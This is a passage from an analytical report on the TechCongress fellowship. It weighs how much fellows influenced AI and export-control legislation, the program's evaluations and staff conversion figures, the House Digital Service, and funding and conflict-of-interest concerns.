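The weakest of these matches is between Matthew Spence and a white paper that Senator Bill Cassidy released in September 2023. Spence worked in Cassidy's personal office on cybersecurity, privacy, AI, customs and foreign policy. The paper, which was not a bill, covers AI in health, education and labor, so AI is its only overlap with Spence's listed work. Cassidy issued it as the senior Republican on the committee responsible for those three subjects, and that committee has its own staff. Akin also placed an AAAS fellow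 in Cassidy's office that same week.

### AI and export controls from 2024 to 2026

Jason Liang, a January 2024 fellow, covered AI for Representative Don Beyer, whose best-known AI bill would make developers of large models publish information about their training data and risks. Beyer first introduced that bill in December 2023, before Liang arrived, so Liang might have worked on later revisions but not on the original.

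A better match is Matt Burtell, who joined Senator Cynthia Lummis's office in early 2025 to work on AI and competition policy, according to TechCongress. In June, about three or four months after he arrived, Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes a mistake while using their product. To qualify, developers would have to publish details of how their models work and what they can't do reliably. Someone who understands AI documentation could have been valuable in writing these disclosure rules, but the placement alone doesn't show that Burtell worked on the bill.

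By 2025, TechCongress also had fellows at the two House committees most concerned with AI chip exports to China. Akash Wasil covered AI, semiconductors and export controls for the majority staff of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Rahul Hebbar worked on export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

These two jobs offered different kinds of influence. The select committee can investigate and recommend but can't approve legislation, so Wasil's work would mostly appear in reports, letters and hearings. In April 2025 the committee published an investigation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, including how it had obtained American chips. Wasil had been there for a couple of months at most, and the investigation could have been under way before he arrived. The Foreign Affairs Committee has authority over export control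 law, so Hebbar was closer to where members amend and vote on bills.

Hebbar then stayed with the committee, which hired him to cover export controls on emerging technology, global technology standards and internet freedom, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). In 2026, the committee took on another fellow, Alexander Koch, to work on export controls and semiconductors, TechCongress reports. An export control bill from the committee in 2026 would match the subject and date of Koch's fellowship, but Hebbar, as a permanent employee, would have had more time to work on it.

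Koch is one of 15 fellows in the 2026 class. Nine of the others have AI in their portfolios, including Hope Mango on the China committee and Kent Keil, who works for Rounds. Few of the assignments point to a specific bill. Evan Straka, in Senator Mark Warner's office, covers AI and the future of work and is helping to develop AI tools that staff can use to research, track and process information. If the tools work well, they could affect much of what the office produces, but Straka's contribution would not be visible in its bills and letters.

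## Evaluations, staffing counts and criticism of outside-funded fellows

Much of a fellow's work never produces a public document, so the people in the office are the best source on it. David Shorr, a policy expert, interviewed ten fellows, five of them still serving, on behalf of TechCongress for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018). Shorr also interviewed seven senior staffers who between them had supervised eight of the ten. Four of these staffers worked for Democrats and three for Republicans. Shorr promised not to attribute remarks by name.

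### What fellows and supervisors told Shorr

Shorr asked the fellows to think of their most significant work and say which tools they had used.

| Tool | Fellows who named it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Letters | 7 |
| Hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos or reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioned studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

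Only two fellows named bills, which fits TechCongress's warning that passing legislation is rare. Far more of these fellows had worked on letters, so a match between a fellow's placement and a letter is better evidence of the fellow's involvement than a match with a bill. The numbers are small, though, and the five serving fellows were only about three months into their placements.

Fellows disagreed about what letters achieve. One said letters "shame the recipients into doing what you want them to do." Another thought an office that really cared about a problem should legislate.

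Some of the work that fellows described would be invisible from outside and would not show up in a count of bills. One fellow phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes succeeded.

Fellows and supervisors said that technologists were especially useful in meetings with companies and interest groups. A lobbyist might claim that a privacy rule is technically impossible, for example, and most aides couldn't tell whether that was true. Moore recalled a similar problem in his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). Before a 2013 vote on a cybersecurity bill, he needed to know what it meant to anonymize data. He found nobody on the congressional staff who could help, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist.

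One fellow, who had more policy experience than most, credited their success to being "an activist more than a technologist." They thought that thinking strategically and breaking problems into manageable pieces mattered more than technical knowledge. Shorr replies that too few technologists have a background like this fellow's to fill a program, and suggests including one or two in each class. But if the fellow is right, an office might gain as much from another experienced aide as from an engineer.

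### The Zuckerberg hearings

In April 2018, while Shorr was doing the interviews, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress about how the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data. Many members questioned him poorly. A fellow who had prepared their boss for the hearings blamed this on "the lack of in-house technical capacity" but considered their own office an exception.

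The fellow was partly judging their own work. The hearings were public, so a researcher could test the claim by comparing the questions asked by members with and without fellows. The comparison could still mislead, because members who host technology fellows probably care more about technology to begin with. In Shorr's sample, the member's committee assignments were the deciding factor in seven of ten decisions to take a fellow.

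Moore later compared the same hearings with more recent ones in *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, one of the program's funders. He says members had "a much more thoughtful exchange" with Haugen in 2021 and Altman in 2023. He also counts 11 technology hearings in the Senate Judiciary Committee in the Congress then in session, compared with four in the two years before Zuckerberg testified.

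Both changes have other explanations. Haugen had come to expose Facebook's practices and Altman was asking for regulation, so both were less defensive witnesses than Zuckerberg. The fellows' AI assignments jumped only after ChatGPT came out, though Moore also attributes Congress's interest in AI to the technologists in its offices.

### How far the evaluation can be trusted

Shorr's study "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness," and Shorr put advice on TechCongress's operations in a separate, confidential report. Moore helped choose the study's questions. The Ford Foundation, which also funds TechCongress, paid for the study, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*.

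Shorr had no comparison group of offices without fellows. As the closest substitute, Shorr asked supervisors how TechCongress fellows compared with fellows from other programs. One supervisor rated them above some of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellows, who "tend to want to watch." Another preferred them to AAAS fellows, who found it hard to work outside their research specialty. Moore had modeled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson program, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

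This is useful praise from people who had seen the work. However, it compares one source of free help with another, and doesn't show what an office would have achieved without a fellow.

### Do offices go on to hire technologists?

TechCongress's theory is that a useful fellow shows the value of technical staff to an office, which then creates and pays for a technology job. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *TechCongress*, defines success as Congress fixing its own shortage of technologists so that the program is "no longer necessary."

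Moore originally expected fellows to return to industry after a year. He told Siegel Family Endowment that he changed his mind because people become more effective the longer they stay. He estimates that a fellow produces one unit of work in the first year, three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth, so someone who stayed four years would produce as much as 40 one-year fellows. Moore offers no measurements to support these figures, but if they are even roughly right, how long converted fellows stay matters a great deal.

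FedScoop reported that TechCongress had hosted 13 fellows by August 2018. Six were still serving, and two of the seven who had finished had converted and stayed on. They were Chris Soghoian in Wyden's office and Sunmin Kim in Senator Brian Schatz's. By December 2025, TechCongress counted 35 conversions among 130 fellows, or about 27%, a similar share to 2018.

The counts in between are less certain. In 2022, MeriTalk reported that 15 of 65 fellows had moved into full-time roles, while a FedScoop article reposted by TechCongress put the number at about 20.

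TechCongress describes 35 alumni as "serving as staffers," but it gets this number by adding five new hires to 30 earlier ones, without subtracting anyone who has left. The figure is therefore the number of fellows who have ever moved into staff jobs, and the number still working in Congress is probably lower.

It's also unclear how many of the jobs were new. Of the five fellows who moved into staff jobs in 2025, Dhruv Kathuria and Joshua Chavez became legislative assistants, a standard job in a member's office, and both also cover trade. Ilona Bodnar became a "technical policy advisor" to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which sounds more like a job designed for a technologist. An office that fills an existing job with a technologist still gains expertise, but TechCongress's theory requires offices to value that expertise enough to create jobs for it.

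Congress has about 3,500 legislative staff, so 35 people would be 1% of them. They would be a much smaller share of everyone who works there, since the House alone has about 10,000 members, officers and staff, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer. But TechCongress says only seven legislative staffers had formal technology training in 2015, and Moore estimated in 2021 that fewer than 20 had a technology background. These counts may not be fully comparable, because the program has widened its idea of who is a technologist.

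TechCongress has fallen short of its own targets. In 2022 the Knight Foundation gave it $2.5 million to expand to 24 fellows a year and move a third of them into congressional staff jobs, and Moore hoped to have about 60 technologists on staff by 2026. Between the grant and the end of 2025, the program placed 65 more fellows, fewer than 20 a year. Even if all 35 fellows who took staff jobs were still in Congress, they would make up little more than half of the 60.

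None of these figures show how many fellows would have found government jobs without the program. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, studied this question for four other public service fellowships in *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, which compared fellows with finalists who had similar backgrounds and motivation but didn't take part. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the program, and the gap shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship.

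That result makes it plausible that TechCongress also changes its fellows' careers, though they may differ from the people in the study. TechCongress could run the same comparison. Moore says it had 865 applicants in one year, so it should have plenty of finalists to follow.

### The House Digital Service

The strongest official credit TechCongress fellows have received is for work on the House's own technology rather than on legislation. In 2020, the program ran a one-time Congressional Digital Service fellowship to help Congress work remotely during the pandemic. The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress hosted the fellows and lent them to the offices that run the House's systems.

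In January 2022 the House announced a permanent digital service. Moore called it "a direct result" of the fellows' work, according to Government Executive's *The Hill Gets Serious About Digital Services* (2022). TechCongress' *The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship* describes their role more modestly, as "a catalytic part."

Derek Kilmer, chair of the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, largely agreed with Moore. In *Congress and Technology* (2022), the committee's record of a June hearing, he lists projects that four fellows worked on and says, "These small wins resulted in the creation of an official House Digital Service." Members rarely credit fellows this directly. But Kilmer was also praising his own committee, which had recommended a task force on the idea and hosted the fellows.

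The fellows' own account, *The Congressional Digital Service Pilot Report* (Bogan, Prokop and colleagues, 2022), traces the idea for a congressional digital service to several people outside the program, including Steve Dwyer, an aide to House Majority Leader Steny Hoyer. In March 2019, more than a year before the fellows arrived, Hoyer announced that he and the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, were committed to creating one. Democracy Fund's *General Operating Support* lists a grant to a different nonprofit, the OpenGov Foundation, to plan a digital service.

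Kilmer's list of projects includes the eHopper, the electronic system for submitting bills. Bogan and colleagues report that the House Clerk's staff built it over a weekend in April 2020, before the fellowship began, and that a fellow later worked on improvements. Another project, a tool for collecting members' signatures electronically, grew out of software that an aide had built in Senator Jack Reed's office. Two fellows encouraged House offices to adopt it and gave feedback on its features.

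House leaders already wanted a digital service, so calling it "a direct result" of the fellows' work is too strong. "Catalytic" is fairer, because the fellows may well have hastened it by showing that outside technologists could work with the House's permanent technical staff. The service builds software and solves technical problems for House offices, so its creation is little evidence of fellows' influence on technology laws.

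The program may also have inspired the Defense Department's Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Congress authorized in the defense authorization act for 2020. Moore testified that the fellowship was modeled on TechCongress. The provision doesn't mention TechCongress, but it similarly allows one-year placements of people with technical training in congressional offices.

### Congress's wider technology capacity

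Outside assessments support TechCongress's view that Congress is short of expertise. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81% of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important," but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center interviewed members, staffers and outside experts for two reports and found nobody who thought Congress had enough scientific and technical expertise.

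More recently, Wilson (2026) of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works to modernize legislatures, testified to House appropriators that congressional staff feel behind on using AI in their own work and are unsure what the rules allow. The House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding. Wilson proposed a new Office of Congressional Capacity and Technology. A few dozen technologists could advise on AI bills, but thousands of other staffers would still need training and approved tools.

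These assessments describe Congress as a whole and can't show how much worse off it would be without TechCongress. Other sources of expertise also changed during the same years. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, set up a science and technology team in 2019. Fellows can use such help, and one fellow Shorr interviewed commissioned many studies from research services such as GAO.

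GAO employs thousands of people, so changes to its budget could easily outweigh anything a small fellowship adds. In June 2025, a House subcommittee approved a bill that would have cut that budget by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025).

Other fellowships also bring technologists into Congress, so TechCongress isn't responsible for every technologist who moves from a fellowship to a staff job. For example, the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon AI fellow full-time by October 2023. Georgetown University instead trains existing congressional staff, according to the McCourt School's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*. This training could improve Congress's technology capacity without changing the number of technologists.

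### The conflict-of-interest objection

Critics of outside-funded fellowships worry that funders gain influence over legislation. The 2023 Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made this case against Horizon. Tim Stretton of POGO argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests. Open Philanthropy, Horizon's early funder, had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the licensing rules under discussion in the Senate would protect such companies from smaller competitors.

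Horizon director Remco Zwetsloot replied that the program doesn't pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks, or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine denied any financial motive and argued that the rules would burden the leading companies most. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which weakens the idea that fellows were serving the company's interests.

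A funder without a financial motive can still influence policy by paying for people who already share its views. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that the program also valued ideological diversity.

Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS fund congressional technology fellows too. AAAS said that five AI companies supplied roughly 35% of the funding for its AI fellowship but had no say in choosing or placing fellows. TechCongress says it accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations. It also says that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget and that funders have no influence over who becomes a fellow, how fellows train or where they work.

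### Who funds TechCongress

The grant records fit the ban on corporate money, since the major donors they name are foundations. ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation*, which compiles the nonprofit's tax filings, shows that TechCongress took in $4.63 million in 2024 and spent $2.89 million. The Ford Foundation gave it $615,000 for the year from October 2023. That is 13% of TechCongress's 2024 revenue but 21% of its spending, so whether Ford exceeded the 20% cap depends on whether "budget" means revenue or spending.

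TechCongress would have to spread Knight's $2.5 million grant over more than four years to keep it under 20% of annual spending at the 2024 level. TechCongress gave no end date when it announced the grant, though FedScoop's figure of 120 new fellows, at 24 a year, implies about five years. Knight has long been a major funder and had given $3.9 million in total by 2022.

Other foundations' grants are well under the cap. Hewlett gave $500,000 over two years from July 2023, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 over three years, also starting in 2023. TechCongress also had $6.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024, enough for about two years of spending, so it could afford to lose a funder that made unwelcome demands.

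TechCongress bans corporate funding, but its money can still come from fortunes made in technology. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, helped pay for the 2020 digital service fellowship.

Another criticism is partisan. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile from a conservative research group, notes that Moore worked for a Democrat and ran training programs for Democratic staff. TechCongress divides its fellows equally between the parties' offices, which is a reasonable answer because fellows in Republican offices work for Republican supervisors.

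The conflict-of-interest objection is weaker against TechCongress than against Horizon. TechCongress has several large funders, and the Politico article doesn't accuse any of its fellows of serving a funder's interests. But Stretton's standard would still apply if a foundation that funded TechCongress also wanted a particular technology law.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico in 2023 that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Moore had called for similar disclosure in his 2021 testimony to Congress. He proposed a public register of every outside-funded fellow, showing where they work, how much funding they receive, who originally provided it and which organizations passed it on. He also wanted to bar fellows from lobbying their host offices for a year after they leave.
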